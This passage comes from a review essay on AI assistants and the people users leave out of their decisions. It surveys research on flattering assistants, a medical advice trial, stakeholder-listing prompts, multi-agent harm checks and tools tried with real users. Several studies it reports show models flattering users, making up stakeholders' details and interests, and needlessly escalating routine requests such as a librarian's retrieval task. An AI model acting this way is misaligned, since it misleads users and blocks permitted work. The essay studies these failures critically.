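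These results do not contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, who measured whether people felt they were in the right and wanted to make amends. But they make it less likely that removing flattery is enough. An assistant could stop praising the clinic manager's plan, set out the case for and against it, and still leave her thinking no more about carers than before.

Over three weeks, users of the affirming assistant also became slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral assistant, with averages of 5.51 and 5.70 out of 7. They were also more inclined to go to the assistant for advice, relative to their friends and family. Friends and family often ask questions like "have you asked your sister about this?", so someone who consults them less may lose another way of finding an omission. The link to omissions is an inference, since Ibrahim and colleagues did not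 count them.

### Incomplete descriptions in a medical trial

People in a conflict have a reason to tell the story in their own favour, but people also leave things out when they have every reason to be accurate. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom in late 2024. Participants read a description of a patient, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and acted as that patient. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

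Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now outdated, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. When the models were given the full description directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were no better at choosing what to do than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

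Incomplete descriptions explain only part of this. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, averaged over the three models. The success rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points between the full description and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Missing information and the models' own mistakes contributed mainly to the first drop. In one such mistake, a model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a message where they were not important.

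The second and larger drop occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Some of this drop is unsurprising, because the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation and participants listed only 1.33. But participants chose poorly among the suggestions, as only 34.0% of the models' suggestions were correct and the participants' final lists were hardly better at 38.7%.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned further symptoms later in 7 of those, either unprompted or because the model asked, and added nothing in the other 9. With only 30 conversations in the sample, the true share of conversations like those 9 could plausibly be anywhere from a sixth to nearly a half. The trial gives no exact figure for how many wrong answers the missing information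 caused.

These participants knew about the symptoms they left out because they had read about them. Patients may not know which symptoms are important, which is why doctors interview them. Some participants also narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?". One appears to have withheld information to test the model's suggestions against it.

A manager who has not mentioned the Saturday patients may likewise overlook them when the assistant suggests them alongside six other considerations. In this trial, more of the loss came from stakeholders who were raised in the conversation but left out of the decision than from stakeholders who were never raised.

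The trial also gives a reason to be careful with the results from *DLawBench*. Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with language models acting as patients, and these models named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time. The models' scores on individual cases had no relationship to how well real people did on the same cases. Simulated legal clients may likewise leave out different things from real clients, or respond more helpfully when a model asks them questions.

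### Facts about the user

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues studied advice given when the missing facts concern the user. One of their examples is the question "How can I get in shape for a big event?". Advice to eat slightly less and exercise more is reasonable for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

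The researchers collected answers to health and money questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in those fields wrote profiles of potential users with low, medium or high vulnerability. A judge then rated the safety of the same answers from 1 to 7, with and without a profile. Without a profile, the average rating was about 5 (safe). It fell to about 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable users but rose to between 5.1 and 5.8 for users with low vulnerability, so adding a profile did not always lower the rating.

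Kempermann and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model as the judge and did not formally check its ratings against human ones. A model given a profile that mentions debt, illness and isolation may give lower ratings to any answer that leaves them out, whether or not the advice would do harm. The direction of the result is more believable than the two-point difference, because a judge without the profile cannot tell the runner from the 17-year-old.

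In a second study, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether adding more information about users would close the gap. They added the details users said they would disclose and, separately, those professionals considered relevant to safety, but neither fully closed it. This limits how much a longer form or a reminder to "include all relevant details" can be expected to help, especially for someone who doesn't know which details are relevant.

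The missing facts in this study are about the user, who can supply them if the assistant asks, but the clinic manager might first have to find out how many patients depend on Saturdays.

### Whether to raise what the user did not ask about

When an assistant notices a possible omission, the strongest reason to mention it is that the absent party can't. The manager can correct the assistant if it misunderstands her, but the carer who brings her father in on Saturdays will never see the conversation. An extra question takes the manager a few seconds to read, while losing the appointment could leave the father without care. Cheng and colleagues add that people seek advice partly to find their blind spots, and an adviser who mentions only what the user has already considered cannot help with that.

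On the other hand, the assistant doesn't know what the user has already thought about. A woman who asks how to tell her mother that she is moving abroad may have spent a year worrying about her mother, and a reminder that her mother might be lonely would be intrusive and useless. Sometimes the absent person is the reason for the question. If someone planning to leave a violent partner asks for help finding a flat, asking her to consider the partner's point of view could do real harm. The assistant therefore shouldn't be required to always speak up for people outside the conversation.

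Long lists of suggestions are also a problem. An assistant could list twenty parties that closing on Saturdays might affect, but the medical trial suggests that people are not good at picking out the important items even from a short list. Each weak suggestion also makes the next one easier to ignore. It therefore seems better to raise one or two points that could change the decision than to list everything or say nothing, especially when the options are close.

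The objection that assistants should respect the user's choice is harder to answer. Adults can decide which considerations matter to them, and they may prefer an assistant that does what they ask. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled affirming, neutral and challenging assistants and choose which they would most like to keep talking to. The affirming one was chosen by 54.6%. But they were more likely to say that it understood them best than that it gave the most useful advice, and the people affected by their decisions were not included in the choice. The preference is a good reason to raise an omission tactfully, but only weakly justifies leaving out someone the decision could hurt.

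A question also leaves more of the decision to the user than a verdict does. If the assistant asks "Does anyone depend on the Saturday opening?", the manager can answer that she has already arranged a clinic elsewhere. The challenging assistants in these experiments argued with users or told them they were wrong, so people's dislike of those assistants doesn't show how people would react to a single open question about someone left out of the account.

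AI companies' published guidelines for their assistants bear on part of the dispute. According to Gringras, Anthropic's position is that helpfulness takes priority over harmlessness when withholding something would cause harm, and OpenAI's guidelines contain similar statements. This supports giving a patient the medical information he needs, which is what Gringras tested. The clinic manager's case is different because she hasn't asked about the Saturday patients, and they are the ones who would be harmed. A principle about withholding help from the user does not settle how far an assistant should go in speaking up for other people.

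## Experiments on prompts that make a model look for missing parties

An assistant must notice that the user left somebody out before it can ask about them. A prompt can include instructions on how to look for omitted people, first in the user's message and then beyond it.

### The check for unassigned stakeholders

The cheapest search looks for empty rows in the stakeholder grid. An assistant would do it in four steps:

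1. List every person, group or organisation the user names, including any mentioned only in passing.
2. Next to each, copy the interests, values or arguments that the user gave for it, in the user's own words.
3. Pick out the parties that have nothing next to them.
4. Ask the user about each of these, and leave the row empty until the user answers.

For the clinic manager's message, the first step lists the clinic, the doctors, the patients and the receptionists. The second links running costs to the clinic, weekend shifts to the doctors and waiting time to the patients, but nothing to the receptionists, so the assistant asks, "What would closing on Saturdays mean for the receptionists?" The manager might answer that they would lose weekend pay, that it makes no difference to them, or that she doesn't know. The assistant should record the last two answers differently, because only "I don't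 know" is a reason to ask the receptionists themselves.

The second step has to be strict. The manager listed the staff rota among her objectives, and receptionists are staff, so a model that interprets her prompt loosely could attach the rota to the receptionists too. Their row would then look full even though she wrote nothing about what they want. Having the model copy her words instead of paraphrasing them makes this less likely.

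The fourth step matters even more because a language model can fill an empty row instantly. "Receptionists may lose weekend pay" is plausible, and once it is in the grid, nobody has a reason to ask the receptionists. If they would actually welcome having Saturdays off, the grid counts their interest against closing when it should count in favour.

The check will produce some pointless questions. If the manager wrote that her accountant suggested the change, the accountant's row would also be empty, and she would have to reply that he has no stake in it. The check also misses subgroups within a party whose row is already filled. The patients' row contains waiting time, so the check doesn't flag the patients who can come only on Saturdays.

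None of the four studies described below tests this check, but a trial would be easy to design. Researchers could take written cases in which every party has a stated interest, delete one party's interest but leave its name, and give an assistant both versions. They would count how often the assistant asks about the party whose interest was deleted, how often it supplies the missing interest itself, and how often it asks about the complete version. Markers helped models find deleted lines, which gives some reason for optimism.

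### Steps that reach beyond the message

Three further steps are meant to find parties the user did not name. One is to use category prompts, another is to trace each option's effects and what those would cause in turn, and the last is to ask who would object to each option. The table, worked out by hand rather than generated by a model, shows what these questions could bring up at the clinic.

| Step | Question | What it could find |
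|---|---|---|
| Unassigned-stakeholder check | Which named parties have no stated interest? | The receptionists' unrecorded interests |
| Category prompts | Does anyone look after or accompany the people you named? Is anyone in a named group affected differently from the rest? | The carers, and patients who work on weekdays |
| Two steps forward | What would closing lead to, and what would that lead to? | The emergency department |
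| Objections | Who would object to closing, and who would object to staying open? | The Saturday patients, and the doctors who might resign |

The category prompts find the carers because one of them describes carers quite closely, unlike the broad headings that helped the students so little.

The first consequence of closing is that some patients lose their appointments. The emergency department appears only at the second step, when some of those patients need care on a Saturday and have nowhere else to go. To identify it, the assistant has to trace what each event leads to. If it instead works out two consequences for each party already on the list, it may write a good deal about the doctors' weekends and miss the emergency department.

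The question about objections should cover both options. Asking only who would object to closing will produce reasons to stay open, and the manager would miss the two doctors who are close to resigning over weekend work. Asking about objections also tends to identify people who would hear about the change and complain, so it can miss patients who would stop coming without telling anyone.

None of the steps identifies the food bank that borrows the car park, because nothing in the message points to it. An assistant that guessed who else uses the car park would also have to guess who uses the waiting room and the noticeboard. The manager might still learn about the food bank from the receptionists, if the prompt's question about them leads her to talk to them and one of them unlocks the gate.

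### The narration prompt

Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, tested a prompt that combines several of these steps. It tells a model to write five sections in the first person before it finishes its answer:

1. Describe the protagonist: who is deciding, in what role, and what they know.
2. List the stakeholders and what is at stake for each.
3. Project the consequences of each action for each stakeholder, at least two steps ahead.
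4. State what remains uncertain about each of those futures.
5. Commit to a decision and explain it.

The experiment tested the prompt on 100 everyday dilemmas with GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first three are budget models, and the developers of all four have released newer models since. For comparison, the models also answered with no special instruction and with the common instruction to think step by step. In each answer, another language model then counted the explicit doubts and the distinct parties whose interests the decision affected.

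With the step-by-step instruction, 15% to 31% of answers named at most one party, depending on the model, compared with no more than 1.2% with the narration prompt. The share of answers that expressed no uncertainty fell from 50–72% to 1–25%. In a smaller set of answers from Grok and Sonnet, which a third model judged, the average number of parties rose from 3.1 to 5.1. In a case like the clinic's, the two additional parties could easily include the emergency department, but they could also be the landlord and the local newspaper.

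The size of the original problem is less certain than these figures suggest. Cooper and Velásquez report that the rate for GPT-5.4 nano started at 14.6% and also that it fell by 30 percentage points, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. A day later, they ran the step-by-step instruction on the same model with 30 of the dilemmas, and every answer named at least two parties. They suspect that the provider had updated the model between the two runs.

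The narration prompt usually made answers several times longer, so length could explain why they named more parties. To test this, the experiment included a more demanding version of the ordinary instruction, which asked for detail, "multiple angles from every relevant perspective" and a statement of uncertainty, with a comparable length limit. This version nearly eliminated the worst problem, with only 0–3% of its answers naming one party or none. The narration prompt still produced more names in three of the four models. A randomly chosen narration answer would have a longer list than a randomly chosen answer to the demanding instruction about 90–95% of the time, counting ties as half.

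Grok was the exception, at only 57%. It was also the only model whose answers to the demanding instruction were longer than its narration answers. The two prompts had similar length limits, but a model can write less than its limit allows. When Cooper and Velásquez instead adjusted for length statistically, the narration prompt's advantage over the ordinary step-by-step instruction remained for the OpenAI and xAI models but disappeared for both Claude models, so much of Claude's gain may come from writing more.

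Another experiment, using Sonnet, removed one section of the prompt at a time. The model named clearly fewer parties without the stakeholder section, but only slightly fewer without the consequences section. The prompt asks for consequences "for each stakeholder", after the list is complete, which is the version of the step least likely to turn up new parties. The small drop is therefore weak evidence against tracing consequences as a way of finding people.

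### Whether the score rewards long lists

The stakeholder score adds one point for each party the judging model accepts, however small its stake. There is no reference list of parties an answer should have found, and no penalty for padding. An answer that named a clinic's window cleaner, landlord and software supplier would score higher than one that named only the Saturday patients and the emergency department.

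In a later part of the study, Cooper and Velásquez had a language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly to improve its score, with a penalty for any answer that named fewer than four parties. One rewritten version set a target of at least five stakeholders, and another a target of at least six. The original prompt, used for the main results, had no minimum. The table gives the average number of parties named.

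| Model | Original prompt | Minimum of five | Minimum of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 7.20 | 6.24 | 6.90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.04 | 6.22 | 6.57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.01 | 6.61 | 7.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.66 | 6.92 | 7.15 |

Three models named more parties when told to, which is mostly evidence that they follow instructions. GPT-5.4 nano was already above the minimum and named fewer, so a minimum may also work as a target at which a model feels free to stop. (Only 30 of its answers to the original prompt were available for this comparison, so the fall could be smaller than it looks.)

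The version with a minimum of six also includes the statement that "a future generation is almost always relevant". This is good advice for a decision about nuclear waste, but for a decision about a clinic's opening hours it adds a row that the manager has to read and can't act on.

The counts are uncertain because they depend on which model does the judging. Two judging models gave the same number for only 56% of the main set of answers. On Haiku's answers to the version with a minimum of five, one judge counted 0.8 more parties on average than another, which is two thirds of the improvement the rewrite appeared to bring for Haiku.

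The result still has some value, because a model that considers only one party has almost certainly missed somebody, and the prompt nearly always prevents that. There is good evidence that the prompt lengthens the list of parties, but none on whether it adds the right ones. Comparing the model's lists with experts' lists would have been a better test, though still a weak one.

Slight evidence suggests that the prompt also affects the advice. Cooper and Velásquez gave Haiku ten posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Haiku accepted the writer's framing in five replies with the step-by-step instruction and in none with the narration prompt. On ten open-ended requests for advice, acceptance fell only from four replies to three. Ten posts is a very small sample, and the test does not separate the effect of the stakeholder section from that of the prompt's other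 four sections.

### An earlier version with right and wrong answers

Two years earlier, *Skin-in-the-Game* (Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar sequence on the models of the time. The method uses a series of separate questions. The model identifies the stakeholders, considers the main character's motives, and imagines the consequences for everyone. It then puts itself in each stakeholder's place to judge how strongly the action affects them, estimates the best and worst outcomes, and summarises before it decides.

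The researchers scored the model's final moral judgement against an answer key, so listing many stakeholders could not earn points by itself. On one set of 400 questions, GPT-4 got 86% right with this method, 80% when told to think step by step and 78% when it answered directly. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 71% right with the method and 42% when it answered directly. When the researchers added the steps one by one, the largest gains came from taking each stakeholder's place and weighing the best and worst cases.

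The answer key is better than a count, but it doesn't directly test whether a model has found the stakeholders. Each question asks whether a character's action was morally wrong, and a model can often answer without knowing everyone the action affected. To check the list of stakeholders itself, Sel and colleagues had GPT-4 compare it with labels from a dataset of everyday situations, and they report more than 90% accuracy. The people who wrote those labels had only the written situation to work from. A high score therefore suggests that the models could find parties the text mentions or closely implies, as the first step of the unassigned-stakeholder check requires, but it gives little reason to expect them to find a more remote party such as a food bank.

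When they put all the questions into a single prompt, accuracy fell to about 20%, lower than when the model answered directly. This finding probably no longer holds for newer models, which had no trouble following the narration prompt even though it also puts everything in one message.

### A separate agent for hidden harm

Another approach is to assign the search to an agent that has no other task. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) contains 600 scenarios built from sources such as accident investigations and emergency-management records, each with its request worded four ways. The model has to comply with the request, refuse it, or escalate it to a higher authority. In one scenario, a chief pilot assigns a night passenger flight to a pilot who lacks the required night training for that type of aircraft. The right answer is to refuse, because the pilot can see the gap in his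 own training.

Three specialist agents advise a fourth, which decides. One checks for policy breaches, and another checks whether the case needs oversight. The third, the hidden-harm agent, looks for requests that sound reasonable but would harm someone further down the line in a way that isn't obvious. Under its instructions, urgency or risk alone is not enough to flag a case. If the three disagree, each sees the others' reasons and may revise its view.

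The researchers compared this arrangement with a model that decided directly and with one that considered all three issues in a single prompt before deciding. The table averages the results for eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small open ones, most of them from 2024 or 2025.

| Arrangement | Correct decisions | Needless escalations | Correct when it complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct decision | 59.1% | 3.8% | 64% |
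| One prompt on all three issues | 59.9% | 15.8% | 79% |
| Three separate agents | 55.5% | 28.3% | 84% |

The second column is the share of cases that the model escalated when it should have complied or refused. The third is the share of its decisions to go ahead that were right. The agents raised this share, but a single prompt about the same issues achieved most of that benefit with far fewer needless escalations. Three human annotators, given the same scenarios, reached the right decision by majority in 96% of cases and almost never escalated needlessly, so the scenarios contained enough information to decide correctly.

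With the full arrangement of agents, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 66.8% of decisions right, and without the hidden-harm agent it got 67.7%. That difference is negligible given a single run of each, but it doesn't suggest that the agent was finding harms the others missed. For Llama 3.1 8B, removing the hidden-harm agent cut needless escalations from 7.5% to 1.1%. For Phi-4, the oversight agent seems to have caused more of the needless escalations than the hidden-harm agent did. Removing the oversight agent cut them from 42% to 23%.

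Even when the hidden-harm agent was the only one of the three specialists to recommend escalating, the deciding agent followed it about two thirds of the time in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Phi-4. When Gemini 2.5 Flash followed a lone recommendation to escalate from any of the specialists, it was wrong nearly nine times out of ten.

The benchmark has a more basic limitation for studying missing stakeholders, because every agent receives a line that names the "stakeholder at risk". In the pilot's scenario, this is the pilot and his passengers. The agent has to work out whether the named party would come to harm, but doesn't have to discover that the party exists. In the clinic example, a line reading "at risk: patients who can come only on Saturdays" would give the agent the answer to the manager's problem.

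### Short prompts with examples

Long procedures may not be worth using even when they work. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting strategies on moral judgements and on resistance to harmful requests, using GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The simplest strategy was a bare instruction. Others added five worked examples or assigned the model a role. The longest, called a thought experiment, had the model pose questions about the case, answer them, write three summaries, choose the best and then decide.

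A single score between 0 and 1 combined moral judgement and safety. Prompts with five examples scored 0.80, with or without a brief rationale for each example, and used around 1,200 tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word) per case. The thought experiment scored 0.22 and used about 12,500 tokens per case. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer scored just as low.

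The combined score exaggerates the gap. It rescales each measure so that the worst combination of model and strategy gets 0 and the best gets 1, however close the two are. On one of the underlying tests, GPT-4.1 was right 95% of the time with examples and 90% with the thought experiment. The differences were larger for Claude, at 94% and 82%, and for Gemini, at 91% and 72%. The thought experiment did worse with all three models, but by much less than the fourfold gap in the combined score.

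The examples also had an advantage, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge, because they came from the same datasets as the test questions and so showed the models what kind of answer was expected. Not every multi-stage procedure failed. GPT-4.1 had its best result on that same test, 96%, with a strategy that first listed criteria such as intent and severity of harm and then applied them.

None of the strategies asked for a list of stakeholders, and Thomas and colleagues did not test the narration prompt or the questions of Sel and colleagues. They did test the thought experiment, which Sel and colleagues had used as a baseline and outperformed. It scored 60% with GPT-4 in that earlier comparison. The results therefore do not contradict the studies of stakeholder prompts. They are a reason not to assume that more deliberation is better, and to try a short prompt with a few worked cases of forgotten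 parties instead.

A model whose prompt includes worked cases about a forgotten carer and a forgotten emergency department will probably look for carers and emergency departments. That would help the clinic manager a great deal, but it might not help a head teacher who is moving the start of the school day. Cases from very different fields would be safer, though none of these experiments tested that.

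### False alarms and invented interests

If an assistant searches every decision for missing parties, most of the decisions it searches will have nothing important missing. Suppose a manager brings it 100 decisions, 10 of which have a serious omission, and it catches 7 of those. If it raised a false alarm in 28% of the other 90, the rate at which the three agents escalated needlessly, she would see about 25 false alarms and 7 real ones. At the 4% rate of the direct decisions, she would see 3 or 4 false alarms. Escalation isn't the same as a question on a screen, which takes only a moment to answer, but a manager whose assistant is wrong three times out of four will soon stop reading its questions.

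Some false alarms come from the topic of a request rather than its facts. In one example from Sheshanarayana and Magar, a homeland security analyst asks a librarian to retrieve reports and theses for a briefing, a routine request for a librarian. The hidden-harm agent correctly found nothing wrong, but the oversight agent flagged the request as possibly needing a superior's approval because it concerned security, and the deciding agent escalated it. A clinic's assistant could similarly escalate a routine request because it contains the word "patients".

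Asking a model to look for harm may also make it overestimate harm. When people classified the errors that remained on Sel and colleagues' set of 400 questions, they attributed 31% to excessive pessimism and 28% to unsupported assumptions. Accuracy was 62% when the model considered only the worst case and 71% when it considered the best case as well. So an assistant that asks what the emergency department could lose should also ask whether the department would notice the change at all.

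Unsupported assumptions are the more serious problem for a stakeholder grid. The narration prompt tells the model to state what is at stake for each party and doesn't allow "not known" as an answer. In one published answer, the narrator is a project manager whose colleague has fallen ill. The model names the colleague Maya and lists a leadership sponsor whose credibility is at stake and customers who are waiting for something. Most of these details appear to be the model's additions. They make the account more vivid, but a reader can't tell which parts the user supplied.

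This makes the narration prompt conflict with the unassigned-stakeholder check. Given the clinic manager's message, a model following the prompt would fill in the receptionists' row, and running the check afterwards would produce no questions. The check therefore has to run first, on the user's words alone. The assistant can then add parties and interests of its own, as long as it marks them as guesses until somebody confirms them. One of the rewritten narration prompts makes the problem worse by calling for "concrete specificity", since a model that lacks the specifics has to make them up.

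### Long lists and completed forms

Readers can miss the party that matters in a long list, as the medical trial suggested, but the assistant can search widely without showing everything it found. For the clinic, it might work out which of its eight candidates could reverse the recommendation, and ask only about patients who cannot come on weekdays and about the emergency department. The assistant can also choose wrongly, because it has to guess how much is at stake for people it knows little about. The rest of the list should stay available to anyone who wants it.

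Another risk is that someone will assume a completed form leaves nothing out. Cooper and Velásquez describe their model's answers as auditable because the stakeholders, consequences and doubts are all written down. An auditor could check whether each of six listed parties has a plausible interest, but could not tell from the answer that a seventh was missing. One of the rewritten prompts adds that "no party should be skipped", but this applies to the parties the model has already named. If the manager had sent her board only a recommendation, somebody might have asked who would lose by it, but the board is less likely to ask when it also sees a neat table headed "Stakeholders considered".

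The same study also tests debates among three agents, who speak as the decision-maker, the person most affected and a third party. After they argue, a moderator writes a proposal that takes account of their objections, and each agent votes on it. In the first set of debates, 82 out of 100 reached this vote, and 78 of those ended in unanimous agreement. In a later comparison, agents given a plain step-by-step instruction agreed in 63% of debates, compared with 52% for agents given the narration prompt, so unanimity is weak evidence that the agents thought carefully about stakeholders.

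At the clinic, the three agents might represent the manager, a Saturday patient and the emergency department, and all three might accept a plan to open one Saturday a month. The carers, the receptionists, the food bank and real patients would have had no vote. Cooper and Velásquez warn that agreement among their agents "is not stakeholder consent".

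## Trials of tools that raise missing perspectives with users

Researchers have tried several tools with real users, because tests on models alone can't show what people do with an assistant's suggestions. A group asked "have you thought about the carers?" might change its plan, reject the point, or agree politely but change nothing. Some of the tools use simulated stakeholders, which are language models instructed to speak as absent parties.

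### An empty chair at a student assembly

Some therapists use an empty chair to stand for a person who isn't in the room. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, describe a version for group discussions that runs on GPT-4o. They had the idea after watching students at an earlier event struggle to play people with other views. The tool works in four steps:

1. It transcribes the conversation as people speak.
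2. It gives the model the transcript and the topic, and asks for three people whose perspectives are missing. The model gives each one a name, a life story, and details such as age, income, job and politics.
3. When the group picks one of the three, it writes what that person would agree with, disagree with and find missing.
4. On request, it writes a question that person might ask.

The researchers did part of the searching themselves. They told the model that the speakers were undergraduates and that the missing people should not be, and suggested looking among other members of the university and people in the surrounding city. They also required that at least one of the three care little about the topic. The researchers could suggest these categories because they knew who was in the room. Identifying missing people from the transcript alone would be harder.

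The trial took place at a three-day citizens' assembly, a meeting where members of the public learn about an issue, hear from experts and make recommendations. The 19 delegates were students who had to recommend how their university should cut its carbon emissions. Organisers usually choose members by lot so that they resemble the wider population, but these students had volunteered. Most already cared about the environment, and the group included no university staff. Fulay and Roy saw this as a good test because the group was clearly missing some perspectives.

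The students split into four groups and spent half an hour drafting questions for a panel of experts while the tool transcribed. In the next half hour, a facilitator showed them the invented people, and they chose one to discuss. The tool often suggested owners of small local businesses and the facilities staff who would have to carry out the policies. One student said Tony, an invented business owner, "can't afford to care about it". Another pointed out that facilities workers know more about where waste occurs than the university's president does. Two groups brought the panel questions about small businesses that closely followed the tool's own, though the groups rejected most of the questions it suggested.

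Delegates gave the tool an average of 6.2, apparently out of 7, for starting discussion about missing perspectives, and 5.6 for usefulness. One delegate called it "blind spots on demand", and a facilitator said it helped delegates explore perspectives "that they totally missed". The suggested questions scored lowest, at 5.4, because some were too general or repeated what the group already had. This may be partly because the prompt asked for "relatively general" questions. Delegates also found some of the invented people too similar to themselves to be useful.

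One delegate worried that the tool could be "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices" and wanted it to list missing points without inventing people to make them. Other delegates liked the life stories because they made the problems feel real.

The trial shows that a tool like this can work in a live discussion and that some groups will use what it raises. But the students might have thought of the small businesses without it, since they had an extra half hour and a reason to think about absent people. A warning alone had helped the students in the experiments by Bond and colleagues, so a facilitator who asked "who isn't here?" might have got the same result. Fulay and Roy acknowledge that they had no control group and suggest comparing the tool with a role-playing exercise.

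The average of 6.2 measures how people felt about the session, and there is no other session to compare it with. More delegates would not have solved this problem, because the average is already precise to within about half a point. The students' reported empathy for people with different views on sustainability rose from 5.5 to 6.1, but they answered the second survey after a full day of other discussions, so Fulay and Roy don't attribute the change to the tool alone.

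### From use cases to stakeholders to harms

An older study, *FARSIGHT* (2024), included a comparison. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues built a tool for people who create applications by writing instructions for a language model. They first interviewed ten such people at Google. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about possible harms while writing the instructions.

Farsight shows news stories about past AI failures that resemble the user's application, then builds a tree of possible consequences. The tree starts with a summary of what the application does. A model (Google's PaLM 2 at the time) proposes ways people might use it, stakeholders for each use, and harms to each stakeholder. The user can edit or delete any of these and add more. In the researchers' invented example, a teacher is making a tool that comments on pupils' essays. She sees in the tree that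 pupils may feel they no longer get personal feedback. She then adds a harm to teachers, who could spend longer checking the tool's comments than marking the essays.

Starting with uses helps because many stakeholders, like the clinic's emergency department, come to mind only when one pictures what would happen.

In the main study, 42 people from the same company listed possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then used one of three aids on a different application, and afterwards listed harms of an article summariser, again without help. The aids were the full version of Farsight, a light version that showed news stories and possible uses but no tree, and a document that combined existing guides and included questions about stakeholders who were not customers.

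| Aid | Participants | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight with the tree | 14 | +2.42 |
| Light version | 14 | +3.00 |
| Existing guides | 14 | −0.14 |

Practice alone is unlikely to explain the gains, because the people who used the guides had the same practice and didn't improve. The examples seem to have taught people something they could use on a new application. Farsight's users were less likely to get stuck on the examples than the students who saw sample objectives for the decision they were working on, because Farsight's users saw examples for one application and then made a list for another.

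However, the longer lists may not have included more stakeholders. Wang and colleagues counted harms, so participants could lengthen their lists by adding harms to the same users. Exploring many stakeholders in the tree also doesn't seem to have caused the gain, because the light version did at least as well as the full one while showing only one direct stakeholder for each use. Participants' comments are more encouraging, since they suggest that the tool shifted people's attention from the model to its users and to indirect stakeholders.

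Seven people with experience in responsible AI, including four of the paper's authors, helped rate how likely and severe the harms were. The average ratings hardly changed, but this is only weak evidence that people listed more harms without lowering their quality. The raters barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so the ratings could easily have hidden a change in quality.

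### Asking a group for excluded stakeholders

Farsight's users worked alone, but a group can question a suggestion before accepting it. In *Ethics Training Agents*, Seo, Jang and colleagues (2026) put three students into an online discussion with three AI participants and an AI facilitator, all running on GPT-4o. The AI participants played a social welfare student who stressed care for others, a philosophy student who stressed duties, and an engineering student who stressed practicality.

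The discussion follows a workshop game called Judgment Call. The group first names the direct, indirect and excluded stakeholders of a technology. Each member then writes reviews of it as one of those stakeholders, and the group uses the reviews to identify problems and propose solutions. Seo and colleagues tried this with 15 groups, made up of 45 science and engineering undergraduates, who discussed a smart lens with a tiny camera that records what its wearer sees.

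One exchange from the discussions shows how this can help. A student had written that everyone indirectly affected was a stakeholder, which is true but too broad for a group to use. An AI participant then suggested "a pedestrian walking on the street", and the student said this made the idea clearer. The pedestrian is in much the same position as the passers-by in the plaza experiment.

In another group, a student named the data manager of the company that made the lens, without saying why. An AI participant asked what he meant, and he replied that a data manager might misuse people's information. He later said he had named the manager without much thought. The AI participant's question resembles the check for unassigned stakeholders, and it got a real person to think further. But his answer was about what the manager might do to others, so the manager's own interest was still missing. A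 better question would have been "What is at stake for the data manager?"

The study had no comparison group. Students rated their own ethical awareness and reasoning before and after the session, and the ratings rose by about 1.4 and 1.3 standard deviations, which are very large increases. But the ratings measured agreement with statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions". Students who had just spent an hour discussing consequences would probably agree more strongly whether or not AI had taken part. The published results also don't show whether the groups identified more of the people the lens would affect.

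Seo and colleagues explain that a fair comparison would be hard to design. Removing the AI participants would halve the group, and replacing them with people would change several things at once. One option would be to keep all six members but tell the AI participants in half the groups not to suggest stakeholders. Researchers could then compare the stakeholder lists from the two sets of groups to measure the effect of those suggestions.

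In the study, students rated the other students in their group higher than any of the AI participants for contribution, diversity of perspective and influence. They complained that the AI participants agreed with almost everything. Even so, they put 59 of their 74 questions (80%) to the AI participants, when they would have put 60% to them if they had spread their questions evenly. Some found it easier to question an AI than to risk seeming confrontational to another student.

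### Networks of simulated stakeholders

A simulated stakeholder can also suggest other stakeholders. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) used this method to look for risks of AI companion chatbots. The search began with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, user and regulator. A model speaking for each role named others who were significantly affected or had influence, then did the same for each new role. The system merged near-duplicates and stopped when it found no new roles or reached a set limit.

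The system then linked the roles into a network, in which each simulated stakeholder received risks from those linked to it and added its own. It then ranked the risks. One ranking favoured roles that connect otherwise separate groups, such as a parent who links a child's home life with the companies and schools that supply the child's technology.

Zhou and colleagues compared the results with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had produced in workshops. They matched the systems' risks to the practitioners' and scored only those that matched. The table shows novelty scores out of 5.

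| Method | Novelty |
|---|---|
| One model asked for an expert's list | 2.32 |
| Simulated stakeholders without the network | 2.98 |
| Network with the five starting roles only | 2.36 |
| Network with the roles they went on to suggest | 3.48 |

Letting the roles suggest other roles raised the score by 1.12 points. The pattern of links mattered less, since the same kind of expanded group still scored 3.22 when linked at random. This suggests that finding more stakeholders helped more than organising the discussion between them.

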